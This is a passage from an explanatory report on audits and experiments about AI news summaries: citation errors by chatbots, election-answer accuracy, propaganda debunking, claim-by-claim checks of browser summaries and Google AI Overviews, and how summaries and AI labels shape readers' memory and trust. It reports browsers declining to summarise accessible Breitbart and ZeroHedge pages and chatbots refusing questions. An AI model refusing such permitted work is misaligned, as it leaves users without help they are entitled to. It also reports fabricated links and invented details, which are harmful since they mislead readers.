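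The tools often named the wrong article. DeepSeek credited the wrong source for 115 of its 200 excerpts. Grok 3 gave links that led to error pages in 154 of its 200 citations, and it often made up the link even when it had identified the article correctly. A reader who clicks on such a link can't tell whether the AI invented the address or the publisher removed the story. In the EBU audit, NRK was concerned that false links to its own site might make readers think it had quietly taken down reports on divisive subjects.

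The tools also rarely declined to answer when they couldn't find an article, and the paid versions gave more confident wrong answers than the free ones. Licensing deals did not guarantee better results. The San Francisco Chronicle's owner, Hearst, had a content partnership with OpenAI, but ChatGPT correctly identified only one of the paper's ten excerpts, and gave no link for that one. Ten excerpts are too few to generalize about the Chronicle, but the result shows that access to a publisher's articles is not enough if the product fails to find the right one.

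The researchers wanted a task that a search engine does easily, so they used only excerpts for which an ordinary Google search returned the original among its first three results. Because this excluded any excerpt on which Google would have failed, the test can't show which technology is better in general. The researchers conceded that few readers paste in a paragraph and ask where it came from, and that they ran each query once and would probably get different answers a second time. Their finding concerns only one stage, the choice and citation of sources.

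### Forum AI's study of election answers

In May 2026 Forum AI, a start-up that evaluates AI systems, published a much larger test. Its chief executive and co-founder, Campbell Brown, once ran news partnerships at Meta. Forum AI put 3,136 prompts about politics, foreign affairs, the economy, health and other subjects to ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. In the widely reported result, the chatbots' answers about elections "failed on accuracy, bias, or source selection 90% of the time", as quoted in The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026).

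Factual errors account for less than half of these failures. Nearly 36% of the election answers contained one, so at least 54% failed only because of bias or their choice of sources. Such an answer could still be entirely true. For example, Claude cited Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, when asked what form of government the United States has, which is a strange choice of source but doesn't make the answer wrong.

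Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench* describes its 12,542 answers as "expert-judged", though experts did not read them all. Former cabinet officials, economists, journalists and others defined what a good answer looks like. Forum AI then adjusted a set of AI judges until they agreed with the experts' consensus 86% of the time, and used them to grade the answers. This let Forum AI grade over four times as many answers as the broadcasters had, but any type of error the AI judges miss goes undetected in all the answers.

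The factual grades warrant the most caution. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026), the company's paper on its method, reports validation results for source quality and neutrality, but not for factual accuracy. An AI judge that checks facts also has the same difficulty as the chatbots in finding the right page for a story that may have changed since.

With that caveat, about 30% of all answers contained a factual error. The rate was 9% for ChatGPT, 25% for Gemini, 41% for Claude and 43% for Grok. These results are for the versions available on 10 May 2026 (*NewsBench*, 2026). Claude had the best average score for source quality but ranked third of the four on accuracy. In one answer, it attributed two quotations from Adelita Grijalva, an Arizona politician, to Raul Grijalva, a congressman who had died months earlier. The source, an NPR report, had the right name.

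A single wrong detail was enough to fail an answer on accuracy. This rule counts against long answers, which contain more claims that can be wrong. Many of the mistakes about finance were small, such as a share price that was off by a few dollars, and the broadcasters would probably have graded some of them as minor. Other errors would have misled readers however they were graded. One Gemini answer put the rise in Arkansas health insurance premiums at 65% to 67%, but the average approved increase was about 22%.

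Forum AI and the broadcasters agree that new stories are harder. The error rate was 44% for breaking news and 26% for questions whose answers change little, according to Statement's *The Chatbots Reply to Their Critics*.

Anthropic, which makes Claude, told Bloomberg that it would welcome a chance to review the underlying data and that it trains Claude to be even-handed. The other three companies did not comment. Forum AI has a reason to find problems because its business is measuring them. States United's *AI and Elections*, a separate study of practical voting questions such as registration and polling places, reached a milder conclusion. It found the answers of ChatGPT and Google's AI incomplete and inconsistent, but noted that accuracy was improving.

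### Chatbots compared with ordinary search links

None of these audits shows whether readers would have been better off without AI, because none tested ordinary search results in the same way. NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, made that comparison in the summer of 2026, but only for questions in which the user has already picked up a falsehood. *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) describes the results. According to its notice, AI drafted the article and people edited it.

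NewsGuard wrote 30 questions based on false stories that China, Iran and Russia had spread between December 2025 and July 2026. In June, for instance, Russia shelled the Kyiv-Pechersk Lavra, a thousand-year-old monastery, and Kremlin-aligned accounts blamed Ukraine. The question based on this claim was why Ukraine had bombed the monastery. NPR put the 30 questions to six chatbots and four search engines, and collected 180 chatbot answers, 120 first pages of search results and 62 AI summaries from the top of those pages.

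Every chatbot spotted the false premise about the monastery. Across all 180 answers, the chatbots debunked the false story about three-quarters of the time and failed to challenge it in 12 (7%). The other 30 or so answers fell between the two.

The search engines failed on 18 of 120 pages, or 15%. NPR counted a page as a failure only if its relevant links offered nothing but false information, so one accurate link was enough to pass, even if it appeared below several false ones. The search engines did worse than the chatbots despite this generous rule. The wording of the questions may partly explain this, because a search for why Ukraine bombed a monastery matches pages that say it did, while a chatbot can reject the premise.

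The gap between 7% and 15% is uncertain because the 300 results came from only 30 questions. A few stories with little accurate coverage could account for much of the gap.

The AI summaries in search debunked most of the false stories too, but failed more often than the ordinary links beneath them. This is the finding that matters most for AI Overviews and similar products, and it hides large differences between companies:

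- Google showed an AI Overview for all but three of the 30 questions, and most of them were right.
- Bing showed a summary for fewer than half of the questions, and most of those summaries failed.
- DuckDuckGo came between the two.

Bing alone may therefore explain much of the poor average. The result does not show that an AI Overview is worse than the links below it, and on these questions the Overview may have been better. Showing fewer summaries helps only if the product leaves out the ones it would get wrong. Bing showed no summary for most questions, yet still failed on most of those it answered.

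Google's 27 overviews are a striking change from 2025, when the broadcasters found that Google often showed none for news. The questions were different, so the comparison doesn't measure an increase. But if Google still wanted to avoid hard news, it would probably have withheld overviews for questions based on current war propaganda.

Google disputed the method. Its spokesperson, Davis Thompson, said that many of the supposed failures still gave readers useful context and links, and that the queries were "rare". The links could have helped, since a summary may repeat a false premise and still link to a page that corrects it. Whether that counts as a failure depends on how many readers click. Nearly any question about a particular rumour is rare, and Google made much the same argument about queries on eating rocks and the hot-dog championship. Few people may ask why Ukraine bombed a monastery,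 but those who do have probably heard that it did, so the answer matters more to them than to most people.

The test may also have been easier than judging a new rumour. NewsGuard had already identified these stories as false, so others had probably published corrections that a chatbot could find. In research led by Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich, which Abu-Fadel also describes, AI models rejected 93% of false stories that at least one certified fact-checker had addressed, compared with 76% of those that none had addressed.

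Counting failures differently can make the same performance look much worse. *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West* (Lin and Blachez, 2026) reports that ten Western chatbots failed to debunk false pro-China claims 24% of the time in NewsGuard's own August audit. That is more than three times NPR's failure rate, but about a quarter of the chatbot answers in NPR's test also didn't debunk the story, and NPR put most of those in the middle category. A refusal leaves the user uninformed but doesn't repeat the false claim. NewsGuard counted refusals as failures too, and they were the main reason seven Chinese chatbots had a failure rate of 53%.

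Mike Caulfield, who researches digital literacy at the University of Washington Bothell, thought the chatbots had done well. He told NPR that if three-quarters of students got such questions right with a search engine, "you would be ecstatic". He often starts with a chatbot or Google's AI Mode when a subject is unfamiliar, partly because they can find corrections written in other languages.

Microsoft replied that its AI answers are based on search results and encouraged users to check the sources. One answer from Meta AI shows why that can be difficult. It attributed a false claim about Ukrainian soldiers in France to the magazine Le Point, but the claim came from a video that imitated the magazine. A reader who searched Le Point's website would have found nothing, but one who recognised the name and didn't check would have had more reason to believe the claim than someone who had seen only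 the video.

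## Large audits that check summaries claim by claim

A journalist may need several hours to check one chatbot answer thoroughly, and the broadcasters graded only about 3,000. In 2026 three teams published audits of far more text, using language models for most of the checking. One team examined browsers' summaries of an open article, and the other two examined Google's AI Overviews, which the broadcasters had left out. The teams reported much lower error rates than the journalists' 45%, but they counted different things.

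### How the checking works

First, a model splits a summary into separate statements and rewrites each one so it makes sense alone, for instance by replacing "he" with a name. A model then compares each statement with the source and labels it supported, contradicted or unverifiable. Finally, people label a sample by hand to see how often the model was right.

A summary's score depends on how much text an audit checks as one claim. Take the hypothetical notification "Transport minister arrested, denies taking bribes; opposition wants election," where the original alerts support everything except the arrest. It scores two out of three if an audit checks each fact separately, but zero if the audit checks the whole sentence as one claim. Xia and colleagues kept sentences whole in their browser audit, so one unsupported fact failed the entire sentence. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal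 and Montgomery, 2026) split sentences into single facts, which usually produces a lower error rate for the same text.

The models did well when people checked their work by hand. In the browser audit, the model's label matched the human label for 94% of 880 sentences. Two people who independently labelled 269 of those sentences agreed on only 87% before discussing their differences, so some sentences are hard even for people to classify.

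Xu and colleagues found that annotators agreed with 98 of 100 of their model's verdicts. However, the annotators judged each verdict against the pages the model had matched to the claim, so they may have missed support elsewhere. The model was less reliable at splitting overviews into claims. In a sample of 100 overviews, it left out about one fact in six, and nobody checked those facts.

The method also doesn't measure what a summary omits. A summary of a murder trial could leave out the verdict and still score 100%. The broadcasters' journalists, by contrast, could mark such an answer down for missing context.

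### Browser summaries of 13,777 articles

Xia and colleagues had Chrome, Edge and Comet each summarise the same political articles from 15 American outlets, ranging from MSNBC to Fox News. They used the browsers' own summary functions, so the 41,331 summaries should resemble what ordinary users see. The articles dated from January 2024 to June 2025 and the summaries from February and March 2026, so every article was at least seven months old when summarised.

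The researchers also considered Breitbart and ZeroHedge, but the browsers consistently declined to summarise pages from either site, even though the articles were accessible. The results therefore don't show how well the browsers would summarise those outlets' articles.

On average, the article fully supported 82.8% of a summary's sentences, contradicted 2.5%, and neither confirmed nor contradicted the other 14.7%. The results varied considerably between browsers.

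| | Edge | Comet | Chrome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences supported | 88.3% | 83.4% | 76.6% |
| Sentences contradicted | 1.8% | 2.4% | 3.3% |
| Sentences unverifiable | 9.9% | 14.3% | 20.1% |
| Summaries with every sentence supported | 25.3% | 42.1% | 12.1% |

Edge had the best average, but Comet produced far more summaries with no unsupported sentences. Comet may write fewer sentences per summary, or its errors may be concentrated in fewer summaries. The supported share varied little by subject, from 80.7% for stories about guns to 85.7% for stories about courts. The browsers did not summarise left-leaning outlets significantly better or worse than right-leaning ones.

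To find out what had gone wrong, the researchers classified the 163 faulty sentences in the 90 summaries they had checked by hand.

| Cause | Sentences |
|---|---|
| Claim attributed to the wrong person or to too many people | 51 |
| Something the article only implied, stated as fact | 37 |
| Inaccurate wording | 27 |
| Information from elsewhere on the web page | 19 |
| Accurate background added by the model | 19 |
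| Invention | 9 |
| Correction of the article's own mistake | 1 |

The added background, the material from elsewhere on the page and the correction account for 39 of the 163 sentences counted as errors. Most readers would not mind being told, for example, that the Sensex is an Indian share index. Excluding those 39 lowers the error rate in the sample from 18.5% of sentences to about 14%.

The inventions are more serious. One summary said that Trump had declined to name the cities for planned immigration raids because of security concerns, but the article gave no reason for the refusal. Xia and colleagues stress that fewer than 1% of sentences contained such inventions. However, the nine they found were spread across nine of the 90 summaries, or one in ten. With a sample this small, the true share could be anywhere from about 5% to 18%.

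### Changes in slant and tone

Xia and colleagues also used models to rate the political slant and emotional tone of every article and summary. On average, summaries were less slanted than the original for 28.3% of left-leaning articles and 33.3% of right-leaning ones, while 94.7% of neutral articles had neutral summaries.

Rating errors probably explain part of this. If the model wrongly rates a neutral article as slanted, the summary will often look like an improvement. These errors affect the totals less, because errors in opposite directions tend to cancel out. The model rated 39% of the articles as slanted, compared with 25% of Edge's summaries, 32% of Chrome's and 37% of Comet's.

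Edge was also uneven, toning down 53% of right-leaning articles but only 34% of left-leaning ones. It usually introduced its text as a "clear, concise summary", but replaced "concise" with "neutral" in 6.6% of its summaries of pro-Republican articles and 1.9% of its summaries of pro-Democratic ones. The researchers concluded that Edge may treat pro-Republican content differently.

All three browsers neutralised praise of Republicans more often (in 41.2% of such articles, on average) than criticism of them (22.6%). This may not reflect political bias. In a small sample that the researchers read, praise was often in the framing, which a summary can easily drop, while criticism was often the subject of the story.

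Anger weakened or disappeared in the summaries of 56.1% of articles that expressed it. Fear decreased in 21.2% of cases, but 11.7% of articles that expressed no fear had summaries that did. One article began by saying that a fire was under control and then described how it started, but its summaries put the outbreak first. A summary could be more alarming than the article even if every sentence in it were true, and a claim-by-claim check would not detect this.

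A calmer summary is not necessarily better. Xia and colleagues point out that less partisan and angry news might reduce hostility between parties, but journalists also use tone and emphasis to show how urgent or important an event is.

### One in nine claims in AI Overviews

Xu and colleagues at Washington University in St. Louis audited Google using searches trending in the United States. They entered 55,393 searches between 13 March and 21 April 2026, and Google showed an AI Overview for 7,583 of them (13.7%). About half the searches were about sports and only 3.9% were about politics, so the sample reflected current interests rather than hard news.

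Google showed an overview for 64.7% of searches phrased as questions, but for only 9.5% of other searches. That helps explain why NPR's testers, who typed in full questions about war propaganda, received overviews for 27 of the 30.

Overviews were less common for politics (7.5%) and law and government (9.6%), which fits Google's stated caution about sensitive subjects. But the rate for health, also a sensitive subject, was 26.6%. Google did not avoid every big news event either. The overall rate rose to 32.1% on 2 April, when NASA launched the Artemis II mission around the Moon.

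The researchers extracted 98,020 claims from the overviews and compared them with the full text of the cited pages. The pages failed to support 11.0% of the claims, or about one in nine:

- For 7.0%, none of the pages the researchers could read mentioned the claim.
- For 2.7%, a cited page contradicted it.
- For 1.4%, the cited pages disagreed with one another.

One of the contradicted claims was that Artemis II would orbit the Moon. According to the cited source, the spacecraft would loop around the Moon without entering orbit.

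The 11.0% may be too high. The researchers did not read pages on YouTube, Facebook, Reddit and similar sites, and some of those may have contained the missing facts. If those pages supported every doubtful claim in the overviews that cited them, the rate would fall to about 5.3%. Weather forecast pages could also change between Google's answer and the researchers' visit. In the climate category, which consisted largely of weather searches, the cited pages appeared to support only 48% of claims, compared with 93.7% in politics, a category with only 162 overviews.

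Xu and colleagues also compared the sites the overviews cited with the ordinary results on the same page. Social media and other platforms for user posts made up 14.2% of the overviews' links, compared with 49.9% of the first-page links. On a scale of news credibility from 0 to 1, the overviews' sources averaged 0.73 and the full page of results averaged 0.61. But the first three ordinary links scored slightly higher than the overviews' sources for the same searches, so the overviews' advantage depends on how far down the page a reader would otherwise have gone.

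When the same search produced overviews on different days, the text was identical in only 0.06% of comparisons. A reader who repeats a search from the audit will almost certainly see different text, even if the overall error rate has not changed.

### Oumi's test for the New York Times

Oumi's test also measured whether overviews answered questions correctly. It used 4,326 questions from SimpleQA, a set of factual questions with known answers that OpenAI built to test AI models. One model checked whether each answer was correct, and another checked whether the cited pages supported each claim in it.

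According to the New York Times report in the Miami Herald, 85% of the overviews were correct in October 2025. In February 2026, after Google had upgraded the underlying model from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3, 91% were correct. Over the same period, the share of correct answers whose links did not fully support them rose from 37% to 56%. Answers that were both correct and fully supported therefore fell from about 54% of the total to 40%.

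Webb suggests that newer models that reason before answering may also add more unsupported claims. Longer answers would be rated ungrounded more often, since a single unsupported claim makes the whole answer ungrounded. Oumi judged correctness only on the question asked, so an overview could count as correct even if it added a false detail.

Oumi found that the sources supported 67% of individual claims, compared with 89% in the Washington University audit by Xu and colleagues. Much of this gap probably comes from how much of each page the auditors used. Many of Google's links lead to a particular passage. Oumi compared the claims with those passages alone, whereas Xu and colleagues used the full page, so a claim supported elsewhere on the page would fail Oumi's test but pass theirs. Oumi's questions were also more obscure than most trending searches.

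Google said the study had "serious holes" because SimpleQA contained incorrect answers and did not reflect what people search for. Google prefers a smaller version whose answers its own staff have checked. Webb replied that Gemini models' scores on the two versions are within about three percentage points of each other. This is a reasonable answer to the first objection but not to the second, because the smaller version has the same kind of questions.

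The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* adds that SimpleQA's makers chose questions that at least one AI model had got wrong, and intended them for models without internet access. The test is therefore harder than everyday searching, but AI Overviews can use the web, which makes it easier than its makers intended.

The test also did not cover news. Its questions had settled answers, such as the year the Bob Marley Museum opened or the name of the river west of Goldsboro, North Carolina. An overview of a developing story can go wrong because the facts have just changed. But an overview can draw on far more coverage of a major news story than of a river in North Carolina, so the error rate for news could be higher or lower than 9%.

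The New York Times also reported Oumi's calculation that Google gives tens of millions of wrong answers an hour, based on more than 5 trillion searches a year. That calculation applies the 9% error rate to every search, but many searches produce no overview. If overviews appeared on 13.7% of searches, the rate Xu and colleagues found, the result would be about 7 million an hour. This is still a rough guess, because neither trending searches nor SimpleQA questions represent everything people type into Google.

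### Why the error rates differ

Much of the apparent disagreement between these audits and the broadcasters' 45% figure disappears when every result is based on whole texts instead of sentences or claims.

| Audit | Source of the facts | Statements that failed | Whole texts that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcasters, 2025 | Pages the chatbot found | Not counted | 45% had a significant issue; 81% had at least a minor one |
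| Xia and colleagues | The open article | 17.2% of sentences | 73.5% had an unsupported sentence |
| Xu and colleagues | Pages Google cited | 11.0% of claims | 58% had an unsupported claim |
| Webb, February 2026 | Passages Google cited | 33% of claims | 61% were wrong or not fully supported |

Counted this way, the journalists' 45% is the lowest figure, but that does not mean chatbots are more reliable than browser summaries. The 45% covers only faults that could materially mislead a reader, whereas a browser summary failed if it contained even one harmless addition. The broadcasters' 81% includes minor faults, so it is closer to the standard in the other three audits, though it also covers problems such as missing context.

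Xia and colleagues say their results support a less pessimistic view than the chatbot audits did. Their task was easier, because the browser does not have to find the article. But their 82.8% cannot show how much better browsers are than chatbots, because it is an average over sentences, while the broadcasters' figure is a share of answers.

The journalists found significant accuracy problems in 20% of chatbot answers. In the 90 browser summaries checked by hand, 27 sentences either contradicted the article or contained an unverifiable invention, so at most 30% of the summaries had such a sentence. Many of the contradictions were trivial, such as a plural where the article had a singular, but some of the unverifiable attribution errors could have misled readers badly. On this rough comparison, the two products may differ less in serious errors than in the headline figures, but someone would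 have to grade both by the same rules to find out.

### From sentences to summaries

A small error rate per sentence can become a large one per summary. Suppose a summary has ten sentences, and each independently has a 2.5% chance of contradicting the article. The chance that none of them does is 0.975 to the tenth power, or about 78%, so about 22% of such summaries would contain at least one contradiction. If each sentence has a 17.2% chance of being unsupported, the same calculation shows that about 85% of summaries would contain at least one unsupported sentence.

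The calculation assumes that errors are independent, which is doubtful. A confusing article can cause several mistakes in the same summary. A model that misidentifies a speaker in the second sentence may repeat the mistake in the fifth, and a browser that adds background once may keep adding it. When errors cluster like this, the same number of errors is spread over fewer summaries.

The audits suggest that errors cluster in some summaries. The hand-checked browser summaries averaged just under ten sentences, so if errors were independent, about 84% would have at least one unsupported sentence. Xia and colleagues found 73.5% across all summaries. The difference is larger for AI Overviews, which averaged 13 claims. If errors were independent, only about 22% of them would have been fully supported, but Xu and colleagues found 41.9%. Some of the difference arises because the texts vary in length,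 and short ones have fewer statements that could be unsupported.

Even without assuming that contradictions occur independently, the share of summaries containing one must be between 2.5% and 25%. At a rate of 2.5% of sentences, ten-sentence summaries average one contradiction for every four summaries, so at most 25% of summaries can have one. The share would be only 2.5% if every sentence in the affected summaries contained a contradiction. The 22% estimate, which assumes independence, is therefore close to the maximum.

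### How often do people get it wrong?

None of these audits checked human-written summaries the same way, so they cannot show whether a 17.2% failure rate is unusually high. The best-known figures on human error come from Scott Maier, who studied the accuracy of American newspapers. Maier's team sent published stories to the reporters' sources and asked them to mark any mistakes.

In *News Accuracy in Switzerland and Italy* (Porlezza, Maier and Russ-Mohl, 2012), sources returned 3,287 stories from 14 newspapers and reported factual errors in 48% of them. Misquotations were the most common error, followed by wrong headlines and wrong numbers. The sources considered most errors fairly minor, rating their severity at an average of 2.8 on a scale from 1 to 7. When the researchers repeated the study with five Swiss newspapers, sources found factual errors in 60% of stories.

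Including subjective faults such as missing information or exaggeration raises the American figure to 61% of stories, with an average of 1.36 errors each, according to Maier's table as reproduced by Stray. In a 25-sentence story, that would be about one error every 18 sentences. The browser summaries had one contradiction every 40 sentences and one unsupported sentence in every six.

Maier's sources checked a story's accuracy against what they knew about the event, while the browser audit checked a summary's faithfulness to an article. The results therefore do not show that AI is either twice as accurate as journalists or three times worse. The model's errors are added to those already in the article.

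Maier's figures also depend on the judgment of people with a stake in the story. A politician may call an accurate but unflattering quotation a misquotation. Porlezza and colleagues cite earlier research in which reporters often insisted that their stories were correct after sources had marked them as wrong. Sources may also undercount errors, because they may not know about those in other parts of the story.

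Newspapers corrected very few of these mistakes. Slate reported that in another analysis by Maier, sources found errors in 1,220 stories, but only 23 of those stories led to a correction. That is less than 2%. Bloomberg's three dozen corrected summaries are therefore a poor guide to how many were wrong, unless Bloomberg corrects a much larger share of its errors than those newspapers did.

The fairest comparison depends on what the AI text replaces. For a publisher's AI bullet points, it would be an editor's bullet points on the same article. For an AI Overview, it would be what readers learn from the ordinary links in the same time. For a browser summary, it might be what readers remember after skimming the article, which could easily be less accurate than the summary.

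Human summaries would probably not score 100% either if each sentence were checked against the article. An editor who knows the background may add true facts that are missing from the article, as the BBC journalists in Maynez and colleagues' study often did. Counting contradictions would be a better way to compare human and AI summaries, because an editor has little reason to contradict the article except to correct it.

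## Experiments on how summaries, labels and citations affect readers

The audits measured what is wrong with AI summaries, while experiments test how summaries affect readers. Few of these experiments have used AI news summaries as they appear in products. Most used mock search pages, headlines, whole articles or product reviews, and one used an animated traffic accident, so some results apply to news more directly than others.

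### False details and memory

Sim, Eiger and Kohno (2026), in *AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation*, tested whether a wrong summary can change what people remember of an event they witnessed. Participants watched a short animation in which a red car turns at an intersection and hits a pedestrian. Some saw a stop sign at the intersection and others saw a yield sign. One or two days later, they read a summary that named either the right sign or the wrong one, and then took a memory test. The analysis covered 328 people, according to SmarterArticles' *AI Summaries Rewrite Memory* (2026).

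The question about the sign had two possible answers. Among participants who had read an accurate summary, 83.6% chose the right answer, compared with 44.8% of those who had read a misleading one. Overall, 96.6% of participants correctly remembered whether it was day or night in the video, so most had evidently paid attention to it.

The researchers told some participants that AI had written the summary and others that a person had. According to Neuroscience News' *Flawed AI Summaries Distort Eyewitness Memory* (2026), this made no difference to how many accepted the false detail, and neither did participants' trust in AI or familiarity with it. These labels named an author but didn't warn that the text might be wrong, so Apple's red notice, which says that summarising may change a headline's meaning, could work better or worse than they did.

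A rough calculation suggests that about 39% of participants answered from the summary. It assumes that this share was the same in both groups and that everyone else answered from memory or guessed. Those who relied on the summary would always be right after an accurate one and always wrong after a misleading one, so their share would equal the gap in accuracy between the groups. The others would have been right 73% of the time. The summary did not necessarily erase the memory of that 39%, because some may never have noticed the sign, and someone with no memory of it has good reason to rely on a text that mentions it.

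The researchers planted the false sign by editing AI-written summaries, so the experiment does not show the effect of mistakes that AI makes on its own. They separately asked ChatGPT and Gemini for 20 summaries of the two videos, and 19 failed to mention that the car hit the pedestrian. That omission might affect memory differently from a wrong road sign, since a witness is unlikely to forget the collision.

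Participants also took the test in the same session as they read the summary. According to SmarterArticles, a similar series of experiments from 1978 found a larger effect when people received the false information just before the test. Some evidence suggests that false memories can last longer. The Deccan Herald describes an experiment in which people answered misleading questions about a robbery, and about a third later recalled seeing the robbers arrive by car, though there had been no car. The false memory was still present a week later. People who got the questions from a chatbot formed 1.7 times as many false memories as those who got them in writing.

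Most people who read a news alert did not see the event, so they have no memory of it for the alert to distort. An experiment described by PsyPost is closer to news because it tested participants' memories of articles. Participants either read an AI summary of an article or discussed the article with a chatbot, and some of the summaries and chatbots introduced false points. Participants then said whether 15 statements had appeared in the original. The Deccan Herald reports that misleading summaries and chatbots could both easily plant false memories, but PsyPost emphasises the conversations, so the summaries may have had a smaller effect.

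These results are also relevant to journalists who review AI text, such as the Sacramento Bee reporters who missed an error in the AI version of their own story. Someone who checks a summary from memory may absorb an error while reading it. However, an editor can open the article, whereas participants in the accident experiment had only their memories.

### Emphasis and position

Summaries can also influence readers through what they emphasise. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) showed 2,004 American adults a mock page of search results about raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Every page had four results about benefits, four about harms and four neutral ones. Some pages also had a 100-word AI summary that mentioned only the benefits or only the harms. Everything in the summary already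 appeared in the results.

Even so, it shifted their attitudes. On a six-point scale from unfavourable to favourable, a summary of benefits raised the average rating by 0.38 points and a summary of harms lowered it by 0.40, compared with the same page without a summary. Both effects are small, about a quarter of a standard deviation. Summaries of harms also changed what people intended to do and which policies they supported, but summaries of benefits had no significant effect on either.

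Where a summary appeared on the page had less effect than whether the page had one at all. A summary of harms lowered attitudes by a further 0.26 points when it was at the top of the page instead of in the middle. For summaries of benefits, the difference was smaller and could be due to chance.

Unlike in the accident experiment, participants who trusted AI more were generally more influenced by the summaries. Summaries of benefits also had a stronger effect on people who knew little about the topic. Readers know little about most breaking stories, so a one-sided summary could influence them more than it would someone with a settled opinion about fluoride. But participants could not click on the results, and most finished the study in about five minutes. The experiment also had no balanced summary, and real search summaries may often be less one-sided than the ones it tested.

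*First Impressions* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) examined position in more detail, using shopping instead of news. The researchers asked 278 Americans to rate four Amazon products (a camera, a dog leash, a changing table and garbage bags) on a five-point scale. Each participant read the seller's description, then an AI summary of customer reviews and four of the reviews themselves, in either order. The researchers rewrote real Amazon summaries so that every product had a positive and a negative version covering the same features. They measured how far each text moved a rating in the direction of its sentiment.

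The estimates below come from their statistical model, for a participant with an average rating beforehand.

| Shift in attitude towards the AI summary | Summary shown before reviews | Summary shown after reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Positive summary | 0.30 points | 0.16 points |
| Negative summary | 1.48 points | 0.62 points |
| Average | 0.89 points | 0.39 points |

The rating scale may partly explain the large difference between positive and negative summaries. A seller's description usually makes a product sound good, so its rating has little room to rise but much more to fall. That would not explain the effect of order, because the reviews had about the same influence whether they came first or second.

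Participants consistently rated the reviews as more helpful than the AI summaries, even though the summaries sometimes influenced them more. Wang, Goyal and colleagues call this "unrecognized reliance". A person can find reviews more helpful and still trust the summary, so the finding doesn't show that people are persuaded by sources they distrust. When the reviews and summary disagreed, participants moved more towards the reviews, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. This suggests that people can correct a first impression if they read the underlying material. However, the experiment made everyone read the reviews, while many people who see an AI Overview never open the pages below it.

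A smaller study by computer scientists at the University of California San Diego also suggests that summaries of reviews change decisions. Its 70 participants would buy a product 84% of the time after reading an AI summary, compared with 52% after reading the original reviews, according to ScienceBlog. News readers rarely have to make such a decision right after reading, and they have less reason to expect that a text is meant to sell them something.

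### What an AI label changes

Several experiments have tested whether people trust a text less when it is labeled as AI-written. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2025) used an unusually good sample of 3,861 British adults, drawn at random from postal addresses. Everyone read an article about universal basic income, designed to look like a page on the BBC's website. For about half of them, the article ended with an AI icon and the sentence "This report was generated by ChatGPT, an artificial intelligence."

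The label lowered the article's perceived accuracy by 0.16 points on a five-point scale, or 4.1% of the scale's range. It also made people less interested in learning about the policy, but did not change their support for it or their general concern about misinformation. The effect on perceived accuracy was smaller among people who had first read a short explanation of generative AI, although the researchers had expected it to be larger. The survey took place in mid-2024, when many participants had heard little about generative AI, so the label may have a weaker effect now.

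The wording of a label may also matter. For *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026), Prajod, Cools and colleagues recruited 40 people around a research institute to read short political and lifestyle articles. Everyone first read articles with no disclosure. One group then read articles with a single line about the use of AI, and the other read articles with a longer description of what AI had done, a note that a human had reviewed the text and an address for reporting errors. After each article, participants could spend a token to see which news story it was based on.

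| | No disclosure | One line | Detailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in political articles (out of 15) | 10.6 | 10.7 | 10.7 |
| Trust in lifestyle articles (out of 15) | 9.9 | 10.2 | 9.2 |
| Sources checked, as a share of articles read | 31% | 42% | 46% |
| Participants willing to subscribe | 50% | 44% | 28% |

Only the detailed statement lowered trust, and only for lifestyle articles. Participants checked sources more often with either form of disclosure, though only some of the increases were statistically significant when each article type was analyzed separately.

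The increase in checking is weaker evidence than it looks. The articles without a disclosure always came first, so participants may have checked more later because they had got used to the tokens. Eight said they spent a token because they had reached the last article. In interviews, 22 participants gave interest in the topic as a reason for checking, and 19 gave trust. Checking showed participants the source's logo and headline, which are not enough to tell whether a claim in the article is correct.

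Six of the 40 participants said they had not noticed or read the disclosure in at least one session, although it was at the top of the article and they had been told to read it. The researchers excluded these six from the results. People glancing at a phone would probably miss such labels more often, so an experiment that makes sure everyone reads the label can overstate its effect in everyday use.

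Other label experiments have used headlines, which are closer in length to a phone notification. *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024) reports two experiments with a total of 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. In the first, 1,976 Americans saw 16 headlines, half of them true and half false. Each story had two versions of its headline, one written by a person and one by ChatGPT from the article's full text. Participants rated either how accurate the headlines were or how willing they would be to share them.

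An AI label lowered these ratings by 2.66 percentage points on average. A label saying that a headline was false lowered them by 9.33 points, so participants did not take "AI-generated" to mean "false". The AI label had the same effect on human-written headlines. Without labels, participants rated the AI versions as slightly more accurate than the human ones.

The second experiment tested why the AI label lowered ratings. It did so when participants received no explanation of the label, or were told that AI had chosen the topic and written the whole article, but not when they were told that AI had only improved the style or written a first draft. Altay and Gilardi concluded that people assume AI worked without human supervision, and called this expectation unrealistic. It is correct for Apple's notification summaries, which nobody reviews. But journalists edit the BBC's "At a glance" summaries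 before publication, so an unexplained label could make readers more suspicious of them than they should be.

This does not fit easily with Prajod and colleagues' results, because their detailed statement promised human review and still lowered trust in lifestyle articles. The analysis included 34 people, so that result could easily change in a larger study. The wording could also have affected trust, since the statement for articles with more AI involvement said that AI had written substantial portions of them.

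### Lower trust and better judgment

A label can lower trust without helping readers tell true summaries from false ones. Researchers call that ability *discernment* and often measure it as the average belief in true items minus the average belief in false ones. Suppose readers' average belief is 4.3 out of 6 for true headlines and 3.0 for false ones, a difference of 1.3. A label that lowers both ratings by 0.2 makes readers slightly more skeptical of all the headlines but leaves the difference at 1.3.

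Altay and Gilardi found that the AI label lowered ratings whether a headline was true or false, so it made people more sceptical without making them better judges. The "false" label did help people judge headlines, because the researchers put it only on false ones. A company could label its AI summaries as false only if it knew which ones were wrong, and then it would do better to withhold them.

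An AI label could still help readers choose between AI text and other text. If AI summaries are wrong more often than news organisations' own alerts, it is reasonable to believe the summaries slightly less. Altay and Gilardi's experiment could not show this benefit because equal shares of the AI and human headlines were true. Even if a label helped in this way, it would not help readers find the one false item in the Mangione notification.

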